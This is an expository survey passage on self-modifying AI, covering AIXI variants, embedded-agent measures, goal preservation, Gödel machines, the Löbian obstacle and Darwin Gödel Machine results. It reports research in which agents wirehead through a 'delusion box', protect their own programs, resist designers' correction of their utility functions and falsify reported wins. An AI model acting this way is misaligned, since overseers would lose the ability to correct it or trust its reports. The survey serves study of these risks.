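cₚ = 40 · 2^(L + 1) · O(L²) and dₚ = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(tₚ)).

L is the length in bits of the proof about the program p, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and ℓ(tₚ) is the length of the program that computes p's time limit. O(L²) is the time needed to check a proof, which grows with the square of the proof's length.

The constant cₚ is so large because M may have to check every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), cₚ is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. If the program and its time limit are each 100 bits long, dₚ is about 6 × 10⁶¹.

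M can save its progress through the proofs, so it incurs cₚ only once, but even that is infeasible. Hutter suggested that better theorem-provers might reduce the constants. People and AI systems already search for algorithms far more cleverly than M does. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that has evolved faster methods of matrix multiplication, the problem Hutter used as his example.

The guarantee has other limits. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness, so M may miss a fast program that works but nobody can prove correct. M also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which would include many things people want from an AGI, such as giving good advice.

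AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, provides a similar guarantee for agents in unknown environments. It does better than any other agent that uses at most t steps and a program of at most l bits, but it takes about t · 2ˡ steps to do so. With a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times the number of steps the other agents are allowed.

Hutter's result shows that a definition that takes time into account doesn't require self-modification in principle, if a constant delay is acceptable. But a delay of 10³⁰⁰ steps is too long for a system with deadlines, so whether a practical AGI would have to rewrite itself is still an open question.

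### Does a practical AGI have to rewrite itself?

Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, illustrates the difficulty of distinguishing self-programming from learning by imagining two systems that use the same ten cognitive processes. In system B, these processes are part of the basic program. System A has a much simpler basic program, and its designers have added the processes as content. If both systems improve the processes in the same way, B has reprogrammed itself, while A has merely learned.

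OpenCog, Goertzel's own system, had the same ambiguity. Its programmers could write its inference process in C++, or as a slower program among the system's stored knowledge. Goertzel saw no fundamental difference between OpenCog modifying the C++ code and modifying the stored program.

He therefore proposed a matter of degree. The extent to which a system programs itself with respect to a feature x during a period T is

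self-programming(x, T) = amount of learning about x × intelligence-criticality of x.

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the system's intelligence. Suppose a system learns a lot of vocabulary (0.8) that hardly affects its intelligence (0.1), and slightly changes (0.2) how it draws inferences, which affects its intelligence a lot (0.9). Multiplying the size of each change by how intelligence-critical the feature is gives 0.08 for the vocabulary and 0.18 for the inferences. By this standard, a neural network that became much more capable by adjusting its own weights would be doing a lot of self-programming, even if its code stayed the same.

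This definition works across different designs, but we can no longer infer from it whether a system needs access to its source code. Goertzel expected self-programming to be useful to a system whose environment changes significantly and which becomes much more intelligent when it uses all its resources, but he remained ambivalent about whether the concept was important for AGI. This was a considerably weaker position than his 2002 argument that any finite system needs to modify its basic components to avoid a ceiling on its intelligence.

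Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that an AI would need to invent new algorithms to outperform humans, even if it only showed people plans, much as Google Maps shows routes. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had suggested building such an AI. Yudkowsky's example is Rubik's Cube. It took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can do this with the planning methods of the human brain. The researchers wrote a program that uses a better method, and Yudkowsky noted that they did so "without being self-modifying".

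The example shows that a mind can go far beyond its built-in methods by creating tools that use other methods. Yudkowsky still thought it "unlikely, but not impossible" that people could build a smarter-than-human planner that did not improve itself. He doubted that humans understand cognition well enough to design such a system directly, but this doubt doesn't follow from any definition of intelligence.

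Eric Drexler gave self-modification a much smaller role. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes AI as a growing collection of services, one of which is developing new services. If a hospital needed software to read a new kind of scan, a development service could train it without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler contrasted this with "self-improvement internal to opaque, unitary agents". In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that developers would incorporate each advance in learning techniques into a broader and broader range of services. The collection could then acquire new abilities indefinitely, while each service kept its program until developers replaced it.

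Drexler's account shows that a general capability can grow without self-modification, but it relies on a development process outside each system. A single agent that must operate for years without outside help, such as a probe in deep space, would have to make its own improvements.

People who think an efficient AGI would need to modify itself can point to such cases and to the slowdown from interpreting code. An AGI that discovers a better way to reason will benefit from running it at full speed, because a 20-fold slowdown could make it miss a deadline. Some also argue that an AGI will store many of its ways of thinking as small programs, so changing those programs is part of how it thinks.

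These are good reasons for an AGI to be able to replace its routines, but most of its program could still stay the same. A small fixed program could load each new routine as code the processor runs directly, which would remove nearly all the overhead of interpretation. Some people would call this self-modification, and others would call it learning. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) similarly expected that an AGI would regularly want to modify itself but would leave most of its architecture alone, though they presented this as an intuition rather than a result.

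## Measures for agents that are part of their environment

Universal intelligence and most other formal measures place the agent's program outside the world it acts in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can reach the player's brain.

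A physical machine has no such protection. Its program is stored in memory chips, where heat can corrupt it, hackers can copy it and owners can replace it. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau, who has researched this problem, explained that the usual model can handle some dangers, but fails when something can alter the part of the agent that does the thinking. For example, an agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and limbs, because the model treats these as part of the environment.

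### Agents whose code can change

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents patterned on AIXI that can rewrite their own programs, in environments that can read those programs but not change them. It compares four kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, a goal-seeking agent tries to reach a particular goal as soon as possible, a prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its observations correctly, and a knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

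To find out whether such agents would harm themselves, Orseau and Ring introduced the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers an agent an enormous reward for turning itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximizes utility would accept a genuine offer, but would end up with very little if it was mistaken about the offer. Suppose accepting yields a utility of 100 if the offer is genuine and 0 otherwise, while refusing yields 40. The agent should accept if it is more than 40% sure that the offer is genuine. An agent that is 50% sure will therefore give up its intelligence, and half the time it will get nothing in return.

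Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment both read and change the agent's program. It also gives the agent a "delusion box", a device that can replace the agent's observations with ones the agent chooses. Using the box affects what the agent tries to protect, although it is not self-modification.

| Agent | With a delusion box | If the environment can also change its program |
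|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Gives itself the maximum reward | Acts to keep its program intact |
| Goal-seeking | Fakes the sight of its goal | May look for a safe place to use the box, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Shows itself something predictable | Acts to keep its program intact, but the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Does not rely on the box | Keeps learning, but more cautiously |

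The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, any confidence above two-thirds is enough. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes two, a probability above 1/256 is enough. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself.

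Ring and Orseau also defined a survival agent, whose only aim is to preserve its original program. They argued that an ideal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like a survival agent, at least if the only change it risks is becoming a simpleton. The box gives it the maximum reward as long as its program is intact, so it only has to protect the program. The box needs to alter only the reward, so the agent can still watch for danger.

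These arguments are suggestive rather than conclusive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the delusion box arguments, although written formally, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. But Orseau later told Muehlhauser that the 2011 version of this agent worked properly only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Another problem is that people want an AGI to do many things that would teach it nothing.

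Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, showed that in some environments that can alter the agent's memory, only an agent that acts randomly can be optimal. Suppose a robot must go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and something wipes its memory in between. If the robot follows a fixed rule, it will either turn too early or never turn. If it tosses a coin at each junction, it will succeed a quarter of the time. AIXI never needs to act randomly, because its environment cannot alter its memory.

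### The value of an initial program

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment. It builds the measure in stages, each removing some of the agent's protection from that environment.

Orseau and Ring began by combining universal intelligence with bounded optimality, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell had defined in 1995. A bounded-optimal agent is the best program for a particular computer. The program gets a fixed amount of time for each step, such as a hundredth of a second, and the computer takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one by then. In the combined version, the program outputs both an action and the program that will run at the next step. Its score includes whatever its successors achieve, so choosing better successors raises its score, but the environment still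 can't interfere with which program runs.

The next stage puts the program and its memory in the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. The environment might keep the proposed program, corrupt it, or contain engineers who install a different one. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade it, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI cannot do.

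An environment that contains the agent's program can also discriminate against that program. For any program, there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other program the maximum. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. Leike and Hutter used environments that punish a policy for its actions, but an environment of this kind can punish a program even if it acts exactly like the others.

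In the earlier stages, a separate and infinitely powerful device runs the agent's program. The final stage removes that device, so the environment computes the agent by the same processes that govern everything else. This removes the need for a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The formula also no longer needs separate actions and observations, because moving an arm and receiving a signal from a camera are both changes in the state of the world.

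Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be the contents of its part of the world at later steps. The value of the initial program is

V(π₁) = E( γ₂ · u(π₁π₂) + γ₃ · u(π₁π₂π₃) + … ).

The utility function u assigns the history so far a value from 0 to 1. The weights γ₂, γ₃ and so on have a finite total and determine how much each step counts. E is the average over everything that might happen, according to a probability distribution ρ that describes the environment. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all programs of at most l bits.

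The limit l is necessary because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. In practice, it is the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. It applies only at the start, so the program can later grow, copy itself or spread across several computers. By then it may be impossible to tell where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins. Orseau and Ring therefore allow π₂ and its successors to cover the entire environment, so u can assign a value to the state of the whole world.

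One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent's initial program is the pattern of cells in a small square, and part of that pattern is its "heart". The utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside the square and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders. The grid's ordinary rules alone compute the agent's responses. The pattern doesn't need to contain a description of its goal, because the utility function is part of the measure, not the agent.

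### Self-modification as a consequence of acting

Treating an agent as part of its environment can change which of two programs ranks higher. Suppose program A lets a Mars rover do 1 unit of useful work a day, but each night there is a 10% chance that radiation will corrupt the program and stop the rover for good. Program B spends a fifth of each day checking and repairing its own code, so the rover does only 0.8 units of work a day, but the nightly risk is 1%. If every day counts equally, the expected total is 10 units of work with A and 80 with B. A would rank higher under a measure that left out the possibility of damage to the program.

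Program B modifies its own code every day, but the formula has no separate term for self-modification. B could also protect itself by driving the rover into a cave or asking engineers on Earth to send a clean copy. All of these are ways to influence π₂, π₃ and later states, and they affect the score only through their results. An agent doesn't have to modify itself, but its score rises if it does so successfully and falls if it breaks itself.

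When an agent is part of its environment, a fixed interpreter cannot always replace a self-modifying program, because the extra time, memory and heat the interpreter needs affect that environment. For example, a rover running an interpreted program might brake a second too late and fall into a crater.

Orseau and Ring point out that an embedded agent changes the world just by calculating what its actions would do, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Their definition avoids this problem by comparing programs from the outside. The best program reasons about itself only if doing so is worth the computation.

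Some people told Orseau that the framework is too general and obscures what an agent is. He replied that an AGI might split itself among many computers and robots, and that anyone who found this hard to deal with should "blame the real world". Wyeth and Hutter think the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

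Their doubt seems justified if the aim is to compare agents' intelligence. When the utility is survival, a block of granite may score higher than a mouse. The score combines intelligence with durability and luck, and it also depends on the choice of u and ρ. This matters less to programmers deciding what to build, because they want a program that will do well in our world, whatever the reason. V expresses that aim more accurately than universal intelligence does.

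### When an agent keeps its goals

In Orseau and Ring's measure, u stays the same whatever happens to the agent. But an agent that represents its own goals might rewrite them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would resist changing their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this argument mathematically. In the paper's model, each action consists of doing something in the world and selecting the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a learner follows a single policy whose choices depend on its history.

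Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and wants to win. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose ten games are left and the agent expects to win 80% of them if it keeps its goal. If it changes its goal, it will win 5%, because it will no longer care which moves it makes. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

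| Type of agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Either | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its current one | Its future one | 8 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent still cares about winning but assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so it sees no difference between the options and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would start losing, so it keeps its goal.

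Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions in the situations it reaches. An earlier result had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The proof supports Omohundro's argument, but only for realistic agents, which foresee how a modification will change their behavior and judge the results by their current goals.

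The theorem permits harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster without changing the agent's behavior. But the agent has no reason to make them, because it already acts optimally and its thinking uses no time or resources. An agent with limited resources does have a reason to improve its methods while keeping its goals. For example, if a better search routine would raise the chess player's success rate from 80% to 90%, the rewrite has a value of 9 under realistic evaluation, compared with 8 for leaving the code alone.

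However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and calculates expected utility without error. An agent that makes mistakes might adopt a slightly worse policy and then use it to evaluate the next modification. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to imperfect agents. It lets them make any modification, so that its worst-case results also hold for agents with less control over their own code.

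Keeping a goal is only desirable if the goal is right. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player altering the chess program to report false wins. That would leave its utility function intact but corrupt the information the function receives, much as a delusion box does.

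### Universal agents that predict themselves

Everitt and colleagues tell their agents which actions are self-modifications. A universal agent would have to learn from experience that it is part of the world. AIXI can't learn this, because its hypotheses predict what it will observe after each action but not the actions themselves.

The most direct remedy is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, which can affect its decisions in strange ways.

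Suppose joint AIXI has two buttons and two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it presses the left button 90% of the time, and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses the left button 10% of the time, and neither button gives any reward. Pressing left would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, so the expected reward is 0.9. For pressing right, it is 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore presses left, even though the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

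Wyeth and Hutter proved that this way of learning can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, however long the repetition rule has held, there will be later steps at which the predictor falls short of certainty by at least some fixed amount. AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem, because the repetition rule is one of its hypotheses and always keeps a minimum share of the probability.

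No program can generate the damaging sequences, and in the proof, an adversary selects them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Some of the programs that joint AIXI considers may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly repairs the problem, because joint AIXI can then learn any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with chance, but they leave the question open.

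Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives AIXI and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. AIXI can then include agents like itself among its hypotheses, so it no longer has to treat its own actions as if an adversary had picked them. A program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) applies these oracles to games between agents and to agents that predict themselves. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it would gain nothing from faster code, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

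*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory for several embedded agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. It shows that they can cooperate in situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where agents that see themselves as separate from the world would not. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player runs a similar program and will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

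According to the theory, joint AIXI has another weakness. It is probably too hard to compute to appear among its own hypotheses, so it might have no correct hypothesis about its own behavior to learn. The theory's universal agents are idealized too, since they start with a mixture of hypotheses that no computer can calculate exactly. The theory helps explain how an agent could think about itself and others like it, but not how an agent with limited time should decide whether to rewrite its code.

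### The search for the best initial program

Orseau and Ring's measure accounts for limited time and memory, but it includes no method for finding the best initial program. The number of candidates of at most l bits is finite, but it exceeds 10³⁰¹ when l is 1,000.

Evaluating even one candidate requires averaging over everything that might happen to it. If ρ covers every computable environment, no program can calculate this average exactly. If ρ is an accurate model of our universe, someone has to supply it, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The comparison of the two rover programs was easy only because the example specified the rates of corruption. Programmers could test the candidates in a simulation, but the one that does best there may not do best in the real world.

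The programmers also have limited computing power, since they are part of the same environment. They could write an initial program that searches for better versions of itself, and its score under V would include whatever those versions achieved. But they would need to give the program a reliable way to tell better versions from worse ones, which the equation does not provide.

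## Programs designed to rewrite themselves

Some researchers have regarded self-rewriting as the route to AGI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed building a "seed AI" designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Programmers would build primitive versions of all the parts a mind needs and connect them into a working system, which would then help improve those parts.

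One of his reasons is that evolution built nearly all of the human brain before deliberate thought existed, so the older parts are poorly adapted to it. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't inspect or rewire their own neurons. Evolution also has great difficulty making two changes that help together but do harm separately, while a designer can plan both. A mind that helped build itself could have lower layers suited to deliberate thought.

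Yudkowsky also expected an AI to have advantages in working on itself. It could have something like a sense organ for code, which people lack, and it could absorb new hardware. He estimated that human ancestors' prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold in five million years, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows that much in 3.9 years.

Finally, he expected feedback. If an AI improves the routine that searches its memory, it may become intelligent enough to improve that routine again. But he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". The AI's rewrites would matter little until it had considerable general intelligence, and until then human programmers would do most of the work. His argument therefore presents self-modification as a good way to get from primitive to advanced general intelligence, but doesn't show that general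 intelligence requires it.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) formally defined a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can use any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements it takes as given) on several subjects:

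- **The hardware.** These axioms specify how each instruction changes the machine's memory and what it costs.
- **The program.** The machine has a full description of its own initial code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- **The environment.** The designers supply whatever they know, for example that the environment follows some computable probability distribution.
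- **The goal.** A utility function, u, usually gives the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The axioms also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and each of these can also propose new code for the machine. The machine installs the new code once it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t).

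The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem takes time. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has 100 rounds left and earns 1 per round. One possible rewrite would earn 2 per round but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would find a way to earn 3 per round after ten more rounds, keeping the current code is worth 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280 and the rewrite is worth 200, so the machine should wait. A rewrite that earned 2 per round and kept the searcher running would be worth 10 × 2 + 90 × 3 = 290, so the machine should install it.

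The value of keeping the current code includes the value of every later rewrite it would lead to. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that installing it is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This holds only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. The new program may not be the best possible one, and the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that never finds a proof.

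The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one. In this respect it resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The machine might also delete its proof searcher if the environment rewards only repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

A fixed interpreter could produce the same behavior more slowly, so the advantage of self-rewriting here is speed. Hutter's algorithm M and AIXItl both have fixed proof searchers, and Schmidhuber says this causes constant slowdowns that are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce such delays. In one of his examples, a Gödel machine starts out with AIXItl in an environment where pressing a lever always gives the maximum reward. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's immense set-up phase and press the lever.

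### Useful changes without affordable proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with the usual axioms of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replied that humans can't do much without a proof either. But programmers often adopt a change because it works in tests, without proof that it will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool might help the system or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms that could be used to prove which will happen.

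Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time equal to its probability. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take around 10²³ steps, or about a day on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. For a program of 30 instructions, the same computer could need over 30 million years.

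The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. If a Mars rover's axioms wrongly stated that radiation never corrupts memory, the rover could prove that it should delete its error-checking routine to save time. Schmidhuber suggested using probabilistic axioms for real hardware, which would help as long as the probabilities were roughly right.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that relies on proof has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

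Suppose the rover acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It considers replacing its program with a faster one that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions, because the successor will meet situations the rover hasn't examined. But the rover knows the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the successor will be safe, the rover needs the principle that whatever its axioms prove safe really is safe.

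The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system of this kind can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. So the rover could prove its principle for driving off a cliff only if it could prove that driving off a cliff is safe. It can't prove this if its axioms are sound, so it has to reject a successor that is just as trustworthy as itself.

If the rover has an extra axiom stating that its other axioms are reliable, it can accept a successor with a weaker system that uses only those others. But that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't accept an equally capable successor of its own. Five layers of such axioms would allow only five generations.

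This is a problem for the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggested it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But if the benefit comes from finding later rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good, which means trusting proofs from its own axioms. It could more easily justify a speed-up that left extra time for acting in the environment.

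Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that let the chain of successors continue indefinitely, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that a naive form of self-trust can lead an agent to postpone an important task forever. At each step, the agent proves that its successor will make sure the task gets done, so it leaves the task to the successor, which reasons in the same way.

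Another reply is to replace certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, but it suggests that the obstacle comes partly from demanding proof. People who hand work to a successor usually rely on the successor's record rather than on proof.

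### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on test results in the same way. It improves coding agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold that supplies instructions, memory and tools. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents such an agent as (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The DGM changes only Σ.

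It starts with one simple agent and runs for 80 rounds. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent then attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent in one run had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

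The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on the tasks used from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the DGM without some of its features. When the original agent made all the modifications, scores rose at first but soon leveled off. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Both versions did worse than the full DGM, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements and that the archive helped.

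The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM) of Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) chooses parents differently. Its designers found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. HGM therefore estimates an agent's promise as

successes of the agent and its descendants / all their test attempts.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A itself scores higher than B, but combining each agent's results with its descendants' gives an estimate of 24/60, or 40%, for A and 33/60, or 55%, for B. HGM is therefore more likely to modify B. It still sometimes tries other agents, because it chooses randomly in a way that accounts for uncertainty in the estimates.

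HGM's estimates correlated with agents' long-term productivity at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used. HGM scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, a small lead over two earlier systems, which scored 50% and 53.33%. It also used less than half as much computing time as one of them.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues proved that knowing each agent's true long-term promise is enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that tests are repeatable, only the final agent matters and proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for a single life in which searching for proofs uses up time, so the result leaves out much of what made his problem hard.

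### Better evidence and an editable improver

The 2026 successors improved how agents decide what to change. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. Earlier systems based each change on a single attempt.

Suppose a task depends on five components and one is faulty. After the agent fails the task once, any of the five could be the cause. If the agent also fails a second task because of the same fault, and the tasks have only two components in common, the faulty component must be one of those two. The chance of picking it at random rises from 20% to 50%. The comparison could mislead the agent if the failures had different causes.

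With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The improved scaffold scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model may have done well with a simpler scaffold too, so the score alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different limitation. The DGM has a fixed procedure for telling an agent what to improve, and it relies on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they get better at their tasks. That assumption is reasonable for coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry might not get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent is a program that contains a part that performs tasks and a part that makes modifications, and it can rewrite either.

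The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table shows median scores, from 0 to 1, over five runs.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
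| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have been correct about half the time, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to format answers correctly. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant.

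The transfer test is more informative. Hyperagents that had developed on the first two tasks were much better than the starting agent at producing improved agents for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents from the adapted DGM had little or no advantage over the starting agent. The hyperagents had added memory and performance tracking to themselves, which help with many kinds of improvement. This is good evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown that the process accelerates or continues without limit.

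### What the scores leave uncertain

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best coding systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores above 90% on Polyglot leave little room to measure further progress on that benchmark. The earlier gains are still informative because the starting and improved agents used the same models, so familiarity with the problems would probably have helped both.

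A more serious worry is that repeated selection may favor agents that happen to suit the test. The DGM's results on tests not used for selection are fairly reassuring. The best agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent selected on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5%, up from the starting agent's 20%.

Self-improvement doesn't always work. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested 16 agents evolved by various methods, running each eight times on every task. Eight of the agents were more reliable than their starting versions and solved a wider range of tasks. Three got worse in both respects, and the other five had mixed results or improved in only one.

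The underlying language model stayed fixed in the DGM, the HGM, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the hyperagents. In the main experiments with these systems, people also supplied the tests and the rules for choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its scaffold while it works on a task, but it too mainly changes its tools.

A fixed model probably limits how far an agent can improve, but the limit may be hard to find. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that rewriting the scaffold can make new kinds of change possible, so progress may speed up before it reaches the limit. He proposes an experiment to test this but hasn't run it. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. Programmers showed the same pattern before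 AI tools existed, so the fixed model may not be the cause.

### When growth outruns the evidence

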